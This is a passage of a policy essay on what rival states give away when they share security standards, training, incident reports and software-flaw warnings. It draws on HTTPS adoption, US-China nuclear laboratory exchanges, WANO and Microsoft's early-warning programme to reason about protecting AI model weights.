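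The recipient of a standard may still suspect whoever wrote it. In 2000 the United States adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in encryption, that depended on numbers the NSA had supplied without explanation. Some people feared a hidden weakness. They had reason to, since the NSA did plant one in a different standard, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the numbers came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock. According to Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, that left the NSA at most about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion options, while the known method of planting a weakness needed 70 bits. A short explanation in 2000 could have prevented 26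 years of suspicion about sound cryptography.

### What web encryption cost the intelligence services

A standard can greatly reduce spies' access without exposing anything, and web encryption is the clearest example. Anyone who controls a cable or router between a browser and a website can read pages sent without encryption. With HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, the same eavesdropper usually sees little more than which site the user visited and how much data passed. HTTPS relies on Transport Layer Security, a standard whose full text anyone can read.

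For many years, publishing encryption standards did only limited harm to intelligence services on its own. The first standards for encrypting web traffic date from the 1990s, but most web pages were still sent unencrypted in 2013. In June of that year, newspapers began publishing documents about mass surveillance that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. Large internet companies then sped up their plans to encrypt traffic, and in 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, declared pervasive monitoring an attack that its designs should resist.

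Sites need a certificate to prove their identity to browsers. Certificates usually cost money and took some effort to install, which still deterred smaller sites. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, gave them away and automated the work. HTTPS encrypts pages in transit so that an eavesdropper can't simply read them. By Let's Encrypt's own figures, the share of page loads using HTTPS rose from under 40% when the service started to about 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020.

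James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told reporters in April 2016 that Snowden's disclosures had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. He attributed the estimate to the NSA and made clear that he regretted the change. Later revisions of the standard further reduced what intelligence services could read. Under some configurations of older versions, a service could record encrypted traffic, steal a site's long-term key years later and read everything it had stored. The 2018 version removed those configurations.

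The published standards for web encryption revealed almost nothing about how the NSA, Google or a Chinese ministry protected its own computers, but intelligence services lost a great deal of access to web traffic. Criminals lost access too, because the same encryption stops a thief on a café's wireless network from stealing passwords. The web's designers could not shut out the thief while letting in the intelligence service, and there is no reason to expect the basic protections for model weights to be more selective.

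The size of the loss is debatable. Clapper estimated the pace of adoption, not the value of what his agencies could no longer read, and page loads are a poor measure of intelligence. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, argued with two other former officials in 2015 that fears about widespread encryption were overblown. He had backed the government's failed attempt in the 1990s to keep a way into encrypted telephones, and he recalled that the agencies adapted. They could still break into a phone or computer, or obtain data from a company's servers, where encryption in transit no longer protects it. But these methods generally take more effort per target than reading traffic from a cable, so even on McConnell's view the agencies had to become more selective.

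Web encryption is also an unusually successful standard. Browser makers pushed it hard, and from 2018 Google's Chrome labelled every unencrypted site "Not secure". Other open standards have spread far more slowly. DNSSEC, which protects the system that translates web addresses into numbers, reached its present form in 2005, and only a small minority of addresses ending in ".com" use it. No browser warns the public about a badly secured AI laboratory, and the stronger protections for model weights are expensive and slow down research. An AI security standard could easily spread as little as DNSSEC has, and it would then do little to hinder the spies or improve security.

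Partial adoption could be worse than either full adoption or none. In the invented example from the previous section, criminals have a 0.51 chance each year of getting into an unprotected laboratory. A standard shuts them out but lowers the helper's own chance of getting in by 0.17. Suppose ten laboratories hold equally dangerous models and criminals try to get into all of them.

| Laboratories that adopt the standard | Chance that criminals steal at least one model | Successful break-ins the helper's service can expect to lose |
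|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.70 |

The service's losses grow steadily with each adopter, but most of the protection against criminals comes from the last few. With five adopters, the service has already lost half of what it would lose if every laboratory adopted the standard, while the risk of theft has hardly fallen. Real laboratories differ in how dangerous their models are, so those with the most capable models should adopt first. A helper cannot set that order just by publishing a document, but the recipient's government can if it is willing to make the standard compulsory for its leading developers.

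## What do training and expert exchanges give away?

Helpers usually offer training because a laboratory can adopt a sound standard and still apply it badly. In the invented example from earlier, two common ways into a laboratory each work with probability 0.3 a year, and a standard closes both. Suppose engineers who have only read the standard close each one properly half the time, while trained engineers do so nine times in ten. With the standard alone, criminals get in with probability 0.28 and the helper's intelligence service with probability 0.75. With training, those probabilities fall to 0.06 and 0.68. Training therefore reduces the helper's access slightly more than publishing the standard alone does, but it keeps out far more criminals.

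Training also exposes more than a document does, mostly through personal contact. Slides and exercises can be as general as a published standard, and both governments can read them in advance, but nobody can vet a conversation that way. When a student asks why a rule exists, a truthful answer often describes something that went wrong where the teacher works. Teachers and students also eat together and stay in touch. Intelligence officers use such contact to look for people they might recruit and to draw out facts in seemingly casual talk, which they call elicitation.

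### The laboratory exchanges of the 1980s and 1990s

The fullest record of such contact between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons scientists. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, received a Chinese scientific delegation in July 1978, a few months before the two countries established full diplomatic relations. The visitors included Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai whose links to China's weapons programme were little known even in China. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Yang spent the next 16 years bringing the two sides together. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped to set up the exchanges, so he is well informed but not neutral.

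Yang's guests saw a great deal. In the early 1980s he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit Lop Nur, China's remote nuclear test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of drilled rock for his former colleagues to analyse. In June 1990 five more Americans toured Lop Nur and several weapons institutes. The hosts knew that only two were full weapons scientists. The other three had ties to American intelligence analysis. One of these, Danny Stillman of Los Alamos, went to China nine times in the 1990s. When he wrote a book about what he had learned, the US government blocked publication of parts of it, and a federal court upheld the decision in 2007.

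The rock was valuable because the tremor from an underground explosion depends on the surrounding geology and the depth as well as the size of the bomb. Pan, in a 2026 article for *The Foreign Service Journal*, writes that what visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. In 1996, more than a decade after Agnew's rock reached the United States, Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mining. The institute that had run China's tests declined for fear of revealing the yields of past explosions, as Prindle (1998) reports in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*.

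The Americans were less open with their own sites. In February 1994 Yang brought five people from the Chinese weapons programme, including a general, to Los Alamos and the other two American weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 tour of Lop Nur, and the Department of Energy refused.

A host can often keep a secret even from visiting experts. Hecker made his own visit that October to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. He took four colleagues and learned more about the Chinese programme than the United States had ever been told. But he did not learn that his hosts were exploding a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week.

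The formal exchange programme, which the State Department approved in July 1994, was much more tightly controlled. Prindle, who managed Sandia's part in it, describes an oversight group with officials from six American agencies. The scientists could discuss arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but other subjects only case by case. Each side paid its own way. Hecker thought the controls excessive, and complains that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists because of them. He thinks general scientific research should have come first, because it builds the trust needed for sensitive work. That trust might also help an intelligence officer make contacts.

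### What the Americans taught

Much of the teaching was about how to keep nuclear material from going missing. From 1984 the Department of Energy gave Chinese specialists courses on national accounting systems for nuclear material, and on instruments that measure uranium or plutonium without opening the container. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories. They became the core of China's own system and set up material accounting at the country's first two nuclear power plants.

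In 1998 the two sides spent a week showing Chinese officials a complete system that combined physical protection with accounting for nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans provided intrusion sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and accounting software. Because the demonstration took place at a civilian institute near Beijing, officials could see how the parts worked together without any American visiting a room that held warhead material.

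The training seems to have improved security, at least on the civilian side. Hecker found security at that institute lax or non-existent when he first saw it in March 1994, and he watched practice change dramatically over some 40 later trips to China. He partly credits China's work with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Nobody outside China can say how much the weapons sites improved, because the Americans lost contact with them in 1999.

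Even lessons on dull subjects let the teachers learn about the other side. In August 1997 Americans held a workshop in Beijing on how their scientists help control nuclear exports. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from the weapons academy's main site to attend. Prindle writes that the American embassy valued the event because it was the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work.

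### Why China did not get the coded locks

During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, Chinese specialists also asked for help with permissive action links, the coded locks whose basic idea the Americans had shared with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials turned it down, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought their refusal was very short-sighted.

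The legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states make their own, but a lock is not a weapon, and China had been testing bombs since 1964. A better reason for refusing was that explaining the newer locks would have given away warhead design.

The subject came up again in 1994, when the Chinese side showed particular interest in working on the safety and security features built into weapons. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and protecting materials. By then, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had helped China with coded locks. If they were right, the refusal protected American designs but had little effect on whether Chinese weapons had locks.

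The requests themselves were revealing, since a recipient can expose a serious weakness just by saying which course it wants. A state that asks for coded locks, for example, probably lacks good ones. From the requests and other conversations, Hecker's team concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through strict procedures. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point.

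### The dispute over what leaked

In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a compact warhead carried by American submarines. Suspicion fell on the weapons laboratories. A U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox, which had begun by investigating satellite companies, took up the matter in October 1998. The Cox report, published the following May, accused China of stealing design information on America's most advanced warheads.

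The committee also criticised the exchanges, arguing that Chinese visitors could meet American scientists outside official sessions and pick targets among them, even if the sessions kept to permitted subjects. Di Capua (1999), a Livermore physicist who worked on the programme, quotes this criticism in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* and replies that everyone involved had recognised the risk from the start and acted to manage it. He points out that the committee never discussed those precautions.

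That reply does not entirely answer the charge, because rules about agendas cannot control what people say at dinner, and Hecker values his own dinners in China for the insight they gave him into its weapons establishment. But the committee did not show that the exchanges had leaked warhead secrets. The informant's document dated from 1988, so the formal programme cannot have been its source, though earlier visits could have been. Prosecutors never charged the FBI's main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

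A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence, concluded that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) report in *The Cox Committee Report* that the panel could not tell how much China owed to espionage, how much to scientific contacts and publications, and how much to its own work. The panel's findings therefore do not establish whether the exchanges were a channel for secrets.

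The Cox committee complained that the government had never properly compared the risks and benefits of the exchanges. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the committee had not done so either. Jeremiah's panel asked for such an assessment and warned against giving up contacts that might improve the safety and control of weapons.

China probably gained most from learning how American laboratories work, which neither side classified. Hecker argues that Chinese scientists cared less about particular weapons than about how the laboratories recruit people, organise research and check computer models against experiments. Chinese scientists who returned from the United States brought such habits home, and the weapons academy rebuilt itself along American lines. It also learned from other sources, including American universities and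 the open literature, so it is unclear how much the exchanges contributed. But a reviewer looking for secret facts would have let nearly all of this tacit knowledge through.

The American gains are easier to identify. They include better estimates of Chinese warhead yields, a picture of how China kept its warheads safe, and years of acquaintance with the people who designed them. On the public evidence, the helper's intelligence services gained a good deal from the exchanges.

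### How the exchanges ended, and what survived

China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox report. When the Bush administration tried to restart the exchanges a few years later, General Qian Shaojun, the senior official on the Chinese side, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter.

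Qian's insistence was partly personal. Many people in China believed the Cox report, and the pioneers of the weapons programme found that even relatives wondered whether they had stolen their achievements. A public accusation can therefore end an exchange even if nobody leaked anything. Engineers who taught a rival's AI laboratory would face a similar risk at home. *Containment Breach*, by the House Select Committee on China, lists research papers that Chinese weapons scientists co-wrote with some American public funding. Hecker finds it alarmingly like the Cox report.

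Civilian institutions continued to cooperate. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of radioactive materials at 11 facilities. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, a training centre about 35 kilometres from central Beijing. It opened in March 2016.

China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center has run the centre ever since. Thorpe (2026) lists the centre's subjects as testing security equipment, detecting intruders, training armed response forces and intercepting smugglers, and its students come from across the Asia-Pacific region. The arrangement limits exposure well because Americans could help to equip the centre and plan its courses without entering a working nuclear site. The alarms students practise on also protect nothing valuable, so a hidden flaw in one would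 be of little use to a spy.

The centre still runs courses, but its official American partnership has lapsed, and unofficial talks have partly replaced it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has held a dialogue with Chinese partners since 2018, and NTI (2026) describes a meeting at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026. The experts discussed how to protect new types of reactor, strengthen the norm against attacks on nuclear plants, and use AI to detect intruders. They also discussed the danger of AI-driven cyberattacks on such plants. Thorpe reports that they agreed people must stay involved in every decision that AI supports inside a nuclear facility. The meeting cannot replace a training programme, but it shows that Chinese and American security specialists can still discuss AI at a Chinese government site.

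### Which AI security subjects can a rival teach?

RAND advises the United States to avoid technical subjects, but for security training it matters more whether the teacher can answer students' questions without describing a real laboratory. The table applies this test to three likely courses.

| Course | What an invented case can teach | A question that draws out real practice |
|---|---|---|
| Insider screening | How debt, resentment or threats to relatives can turn an employee, and how colleagues should report a worry | Whom have you hired despite a bad result? |
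| Access control | Why each account should open only what its owner needs, and why copying weights should take two people | Who can skip the second approval when a system fails at night? |
| Incident drills | Whom to call, what to disconnect and how to preserve evidence | How long did you take last time? |

Access control is the topic best suited to invented cases, because much of it is logic. Suppose 200 employees may request a copy of the weights, each request needs a second person's approval, and two of the 200 secretly work for a thief. If requesters can choose their approvers, the two can approve each other's requests. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 199 employees, a dishonest request reaches the accomplice only about once in 200 tries, and the rest go to honest colleagues. Students can learn this without knowing how many people at the teacher's laboratory can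 request the weights.

Screening is harder to teach in general terms. The warning signs are in textbooks, but a foreign service could use a laboratory's cut-offs and exceptions to work out whom to approach. A teacher can explain why debt matters without revealing how much debt disqualifies an applicant. Teaching screening also has a drawback for a helper whose intelligence service relies on recruiting insiders, because better screening would make the rival's insiders harder to recruit.

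A drill reveals more about the recipient than a lecture does, because the students do most of the talking. If visiting experts give a Chinese laboratory's security team a scenario in which a contractor's account starts copying files on a Sunday, the visitors will see who takes charge, how long the team argues before disconnecting anything and whether anyone dares to wake the director. The recipient can limit this by having its staff play employees of an invented laboratory with written rules about who may decide what, though they will still bring some of their own habits.

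Protecting checkpoints is a poor subject for a course between rivals. Checkpoints are copies of a half-finished model that developers save regularly during a long training run so that they can resume after a failure, and each one is worth stealing. A useful lesson would cover how often to save them, where to store them and how soon to delete them. A teacher who answered from experience would reveal to a spy where to look and to a competing engineer how often the laboratory's machines break down.

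### Ways to teach with less exposure

A later programme between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear institutes tried several safeguards at once. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes its six workshops, which ran between 2014 and 2019. American officials had become more worried about giving away technology, so the organisers left out the design of security equipment. They reasoned that China could build whatever it needed and would gain more from studying threats and deciding what its defences should achieve.

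In August 2016 the participants, many of them young, imagined how terrorists might obtain radioactive material and spread it in a city. The organisers invented the city and the surrounding region and supplied the details of both. At a workshop in December 2017 the group used the same imaginary city to compare sets of radiation detectors that might stop the attacks. Because the city was imaginary, participants could debate where detectors should go without revealing where any real ones were. Brandt and Hecker report strong attendance and continued Chinese support, but they admit that the success of such programmes is hard to measure. Their account doesn't show whether the workshops made any material safer.

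Even an invented AI laboratory can reveal something about real ones, because an American engineer who has to make one up in a week will probably produce something like the last one they worked in. The designers could work from public documents instead, such as RAND's security levels, or each side could write half. They could also build a small working laboratory where one team defends a model's weights while another tries to steal them. They could use a model whose weights anyone can already download, so that a successful theft would do no harm.

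Retired staff can teach without returning to a secure site afterwards. Leonard Connell, who had retired from Sandia, designed the scenario exercise of August 2016. But retired staff still remember secrets, and their former employers have less control over what they say. Their knowledge of a laboratory's habits will probably stay current longer than their knowledge of AI hardware, which may be out of date within a few years. Another difficulty in AI is that many experienced people leave one laboratory to join another, and few of them are free to teach.

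Foreign experts meet far fewer people if they train a few instructors who then teach everyone else. If two experts teach 500 engineers directly, 1,000 pairs of people could get to know each other. If they teach 20 instructors instead, only 40 pairs could. The five Chinese scientists who stayed at American laboratories before 1994 show how far a small group can spread what it has learned. Their example also shows the drawback of long stays, which pass on the most tacit knowledge. Instructors are attractive targets for recruitment because they go on to meet everyone, so a short course suits both governments better than a year's residence.

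Meeting in a third country keeps visitors out of both sides' buildings, which prevents the kind of observation that made Lop Nur so useful to the Americans. It protects much less against elicitation or recruitment, because intelligence officers can travel too and the host country's service may listen in. It may also exclude the people who most need the training. After 2013 China severely restricted foreign travel by the nuclear experts who attended Hecker's seminars, and Stanford had to hold nearly all the seminars in China. It used its own centre at Peking University, where the Americans could teach without entering a weapons institute.

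## What do shared incident lessons and reports of flaws give away?

A written account of a break-in can teach much of what a drill does without bringing a foreign expert into the building, and a government can edit it before sending it abroad. Editing matters because a full incident report contains most of what the next attacker would like to know: who the intruder was, how they got in, what they stole, how staff noticed them and how long that took.

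In an incident report, the details of how the intruder got in often lose their value soonest. Once a laboratory has replaced a faulty login system, a spy gains little from reading that it used to be faulty. Details of how the staff noticed the intruder stay useful for longer. If copying files at three in the morning set off an alarm, the next intruder will copy them during the working day. A reader can also infer from what the report leaves out which of the intruder's earlier steps set off no alarm. And if the report reveals that the intruder spent five months inside, a foreign service can guess how long its own operation there might last.

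A list of stolen files may show where a laboratory keeps its best work, or mention a model that nobody outside knew about. The thief can also compare the list with what it took. If a stolen file is missing from the list, the victim probably has not noticed the loss.

All of this exposes defences, but an account of how the victim identified the attacker is more likely to expose an intelligence source. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures within a month but published little evidence, and some security researchers doubted the claim. *The New York Times* later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. An account of how the victim discovered the break-in can also expose a source if the victim learned of it from a tip. Also in 2014, Dutch intelligence warned the Americans that Russian hackers were inside the State Department's network. According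 to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, the Dutch knew because they had broken into the hackers' own network and a security camera in their building. An incident report that revealed how the Americans learned of the break-in would probably have ended that access.

Other laboratories usually do not need to know who the attacker was, because they must fix the same faulty login whether the thief worked for North Korea or a criminal gang.

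Chinese regulators proposed a similar division in 2019. According to Caixin Global's *Making Reference to 'State Secrets,' China Moves to Restrict Vulnerability Disclosures* (2019), their draft rules would have barred public accounts of an incident from discussing the stolen data, the attackers' tools or various details of any particular network. The authorities would still have received their own report first. The draft suggests that Beijing worries about the same details as Washington, and a general lesson could leave all of them out.

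### One stolen login, written up in three ways

Suppose a thief buys the password of a contractor who labels training data for an AI laboratory. The laboratory requires employees to log in with a physical key but has exempted 60 contractors. An alarm sounds if an account copies more than 50 gigabytes in a day, so the thief copies 120 gigabytes over three weekends, at 20 a day. The files include test results for an unreleased model. On the nineteenth day, an engineer looks into a high storage bill and finds the copying. An allied intelligence service, which has been reading the messages of the thief's gang, then tells the laboratory who did it.

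The case is invented but ordinary. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) describes threats as increasingly moving through trusted relationships, including those with partners and suppliers. The table compares three ways of reporting the theft to a rival.

| Version | Contents | What a rival's service learns | What another laboratory can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Everything above | Which accounts need only a password, how much it can copy unnoticed, that a new model exists, and that somebody reads the gang's messages | All of it, including a realistic attack to test its own alarms |
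| Technical indicators only | Two internet addresses and the signature of the thief's copying program | That the victim has found these tools, so anyone sharing the gang's servers should leave them | A quick search of its own records for the same gang |
| General lesson only | Give contractors physical keys, limit the files they can reach, and make alarms add up copying over weeks | Very little that it could not guess | Protection against any thief with a stolen password |

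The indicators go stale quickly, which limits their value as a compromise. A file signature is a code computed from the file's contents, so changing one character of the program changes the signature. The thief can also rent a new address in minutes. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker, with signatures and addresses at the bottom and the attacker's habits and methods at the top. The general lesson is about a method, so it can stay useful for years.

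Sharing indicators can also disrupt intelligence work. State services often attack through rented or hijacked computers that criminals use too. An American list of a gang's addresses might include one that a Chinese service was using, which would warn the Chinese that the Americans had noticed it. The Americans could first remove any addresses they suspected a state of using, but they would miss some.

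Even the general lesson reveals something if readers can tell which laboratory had the break-in. The advice to add up copying over weeks hints that the laboratory's alarms were not doing this. The laboratory should therefore change its alarms before it shares the lesson. A general lesson loses little value if it is shared a few months later, but the indicators could be worthless by then. A body that collected reports from many laboratories could also publish the lessons without naming them, though this works poorly if only a handful of laboratories could have had the incident.

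### What nuclear operators tell each other

The nuclear power industry has shared incident reports across political divides since the end of the Cold War. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, plant operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. According to WANO's *Our history*, Chernobyl had shown them that an event at one plant affected every plant.

An operator sends its report to a regional centre, where staff check that it is clear and complete before distributing it to all members. If several reports point to the same problem, WANO may issue a special report that has the force of a recommendation. World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* says that WANO issued one six days after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and that every other nuclear plant in the world replied in detail within two months.

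WANO took much longer to build this system, publishing its first report of that kind in 1998, nine years after its founding. The system did not prevent Fukushima, and nobody can count how many accidents its reports did prevent. The record shows that rivals' operators will read and answer each other's lessons, but not that doing so made plants safer.

In WANO's peer reviews, experts from other operators visit a plant. The reviews have concentrated on how people run the plant rather than on its design, which limits what they expose. WANO also keeps what it learns within its membership. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that WANO considers strict confidentiality essential to openness. Operators would probably report fewer of their mistakes if they expected newspapers to publish them.

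WANO's members include old adversaries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, once ran an international forum that largely left out Russia and the former Soviet bloc, until WANO took it over and opened it to everyone. World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* adds that WANO already received about 95% of the American institute's event reports on US plants, so Russian operators could presumably learn of most incidents at American reactors. The arrangement has also survived the war in Ukraine. In World Nuclear News' *WANO's Ingemar Engkvist on how nuclear industry helps each other*, an interview that also covered the war, the association's chief executive still counted every commercial operator as a member.

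WANO is weaker evidence for AI security than this suggests, because it deals with accidents, which nobody causes on purpose. Pump failures do not adapt to published reports, whereas a thief who reads about an alarm can avoid it. Intelligence services also lose nothing when a rival's pumps become more reliable. The nuclear industry itself has been more careful about sharing security information. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, launched in 2008 and modelled partly on WANO, works mainly through guides, workshops and courses rather than by circulating reports of break-ins.

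### The 2013 agreement between Washington and Moscow

The United States and Russia tried exchanging technical indicators directly. They had common enemies in mind, since the White House's *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) listed criminal and terrorist threats alongside military ones. After about two years of negotiation, they created the channels described in the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*.

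One channel linked the American and Russian computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks. Each team would continually send the other technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. A second channel let either government ask about a worrying incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that have exchanged messages around the clock since the late 1980s. The governments also added a telephone line between senior cybersecurity officials to the existing hotline.

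The emergency teams' exchange would work well against a Russian criminal gang, because the Russian authorities could find the gang's computers and shut them down. If the malicious software belonged to a Russian intelligence service, the same message would reveal to that service that the Americans had found its software. The sender often can't tell whether a gang or an intelligence service is responsible, so it must either give away some of what it knows about the other side's spying or leave out many of the attacks that matter most.

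A working group to support the agreement first met in November 2013, in Washington. The following spring, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States suspended most of the joint commission that the group belonged to. Little public evidence shows how many indicators the emergency teams exchanged, or whether the indicators stopped any attacks.

The channel for asking about incidents lasted longer. On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The Americans did not have to explain how they had detected Russian hacking, which makes the message a useful precedent for the proposed US–China notification system. But while such a warning helps prevent a crisis, the recipient learns almost nothing from it about securing computers.

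### Labels that limit who sees a report

Security teams commonly mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, coloured labels that show how widely the recipient may share a report. *Information Sharing Traffic Light Protocol* (Stikvoort, 2009) credits an early version to a British agency that protected critical infrastructure. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, now maintains the protocol.

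Version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* uses labels to show how widely recipients may share information. Red information is for the individual recipients only. Amber information may go to people who need it within the recipient's organisation and its clients, and a stricter amber label excludes the clients. Green information may circulate within a professional community but not on public channels, and anyone may pass on information marked "clear". A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source.

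The labels work because security teams depend on each other, and a team that leaks a report marked red will receive fewer of them. This does little to deter an intelligence service, which can copy the report and leave its own country's security team to take the blame. A label also does not override a law that requires the recipient to give the information to its government.

A state that sends a report to a rival's laboratory should therefore assume that the rival's intelligence service will read it, however it is labelled. The label can still keep the report away from criminals and journalists, so it suits lessons that are safe for a rival government to see but would help criminals, such as which common mistakes laboratories are slowest to correct.

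### Why unfixed flaws are different

A general lesson helps defenders, but a report of an unfixed software flaw also helps attackers, because anyone who reads it can use it to break into computers that run the software. The danger lasts until the vendor has written a patch and users have installed it. Careful wording can't remove the danger entirely, because the people writing the patch need to know exactly where the flaw is.

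China's government has arranged to receive such reports early. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes this requirement as current. According to Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023), the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and China's national emergency response team. The response team's partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is a company that has worked for the Chinese military and that investigators have linked to a large theft of American health-insurance data.

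Parts of the rule are ordinary good practice. It bars researchers from releasing code that exploits a flaw, and from publishing the flaw before a repair exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry. The rule is unusual in giving the government an early copy of the report. American researchers report flaws to vendors voluntarily, and no law makes them inform the US government first.

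It is harder to show that Chinese hackers have used flaws reported under the rule. Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year and called the rule a "likely" cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The intelligence ministry also gets flaws separately from security companies. Cary and Del Rosso count 151 companies that together give it at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. An increase in attacks could come from either source.

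Beijing expects Chinese companies to report software flaws to the government as well as to the software's maintainers, as the case of Log4j shows. Log4j is a small logging program used in much of the world's software. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in it and told the volunteers who maintain it, as researchers normally do. The Chinese ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

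The rule also bars China's own experts from giving information about flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer, according to ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security*. A Chinese laboratory could therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but apparently could not tell a joint US–China security body. The loss could be considerable, since the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that Chinese researchers were an important source of flaw reports for the whole world.

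### How Microsoft narrowed its warnings to Chinese firms

Through its Active Protections Program, Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can start blocking attacks as soon as it publishes a fix. Members have included Chinese firms, which protect Microsoft's customers in China but answer to a rival government. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one of them, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

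A more serious leak may have occurred in 2025. In May a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's widely used document-sharing software for organisations. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft told programme members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft first saw attackers trying to exploit them on 7 July, the day before it released a fix. It blamed the attacks on two Chinese state groups and a third group, also based in China, that used the flaws to spread ransomware, which suggests that a single leak could help both spies and extortionists.

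The timing led several experts to suspect a member of the programme, but it does not prove that a member was responsible. Someone else could have found the flaws independently, and much of the later damage came from attackers who bypassed the first patch, which they could have studied once it was public. The Chinese government denied any involvement, and Microsoft would not discuss its investigation.

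Microsoft restricted the programme that July anyway. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that the limits cover members in any country that requires companies to report flaws to the government. Those members no longer receive "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates an attack and can help a hacker build one. A spokesman said at the time that they would get a general written description when the fixes came out.

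The current rules are slightly more generous. Microsoft sends members with a legal duty to report flaws, such as Chinese firms, general information six hours before its monthly security updates, but still doesn't send them attack code. Other new members get guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced ones get it five days ahead. Under the old system, members typically heard about two weeks ahead, so the warning time for Chinese firms has shrunk by a factor of more than 50.

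A government that learns of a flaw six hours before the fix is released has little time to turn the warning into an attack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that going from finding a flaw to a working attack typically took about 10 hours this year, and a general description gives an attacker less to work with than the flaw itself. The short notice also gives the Chinese firms less time to prepare defences, which leaves their customers less protected. Dakota Cary, in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), describes Microsoft as balancing the protection of users in China against the risk of misuse.

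Microsoft tied the restriction to a legal duty rather than to nationality. Beijing could therefore meet the condition by exempting certain warnings from its reporting rule. Governments could write a similar condition into an agreement, but neither Microsoft nor Washington could easily check whether Chinese intelligence respected the exemption.

### Repairing software that both sides use

Rivals can report flaws to whoever maintains the software instead of to each other. The repair then reaches both sides at the same time. This kind of joint work, which the experts in ChinaTalk's poll also rated, reveals nothing about either side's defences. For example, anyone can read the code of Linux, the operating system on most AI computing clusters, and a repair to it contains no information about how a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco has arranged its servers.

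However, both intelligence services lose something when the flaw is repaired. If each has been using it against the other's laboratories, each loses that access. If only one knew of the flaw, it alone loses existing access, while the other loses the chance to find the flaw later. Neither can tell how much the other has lost.

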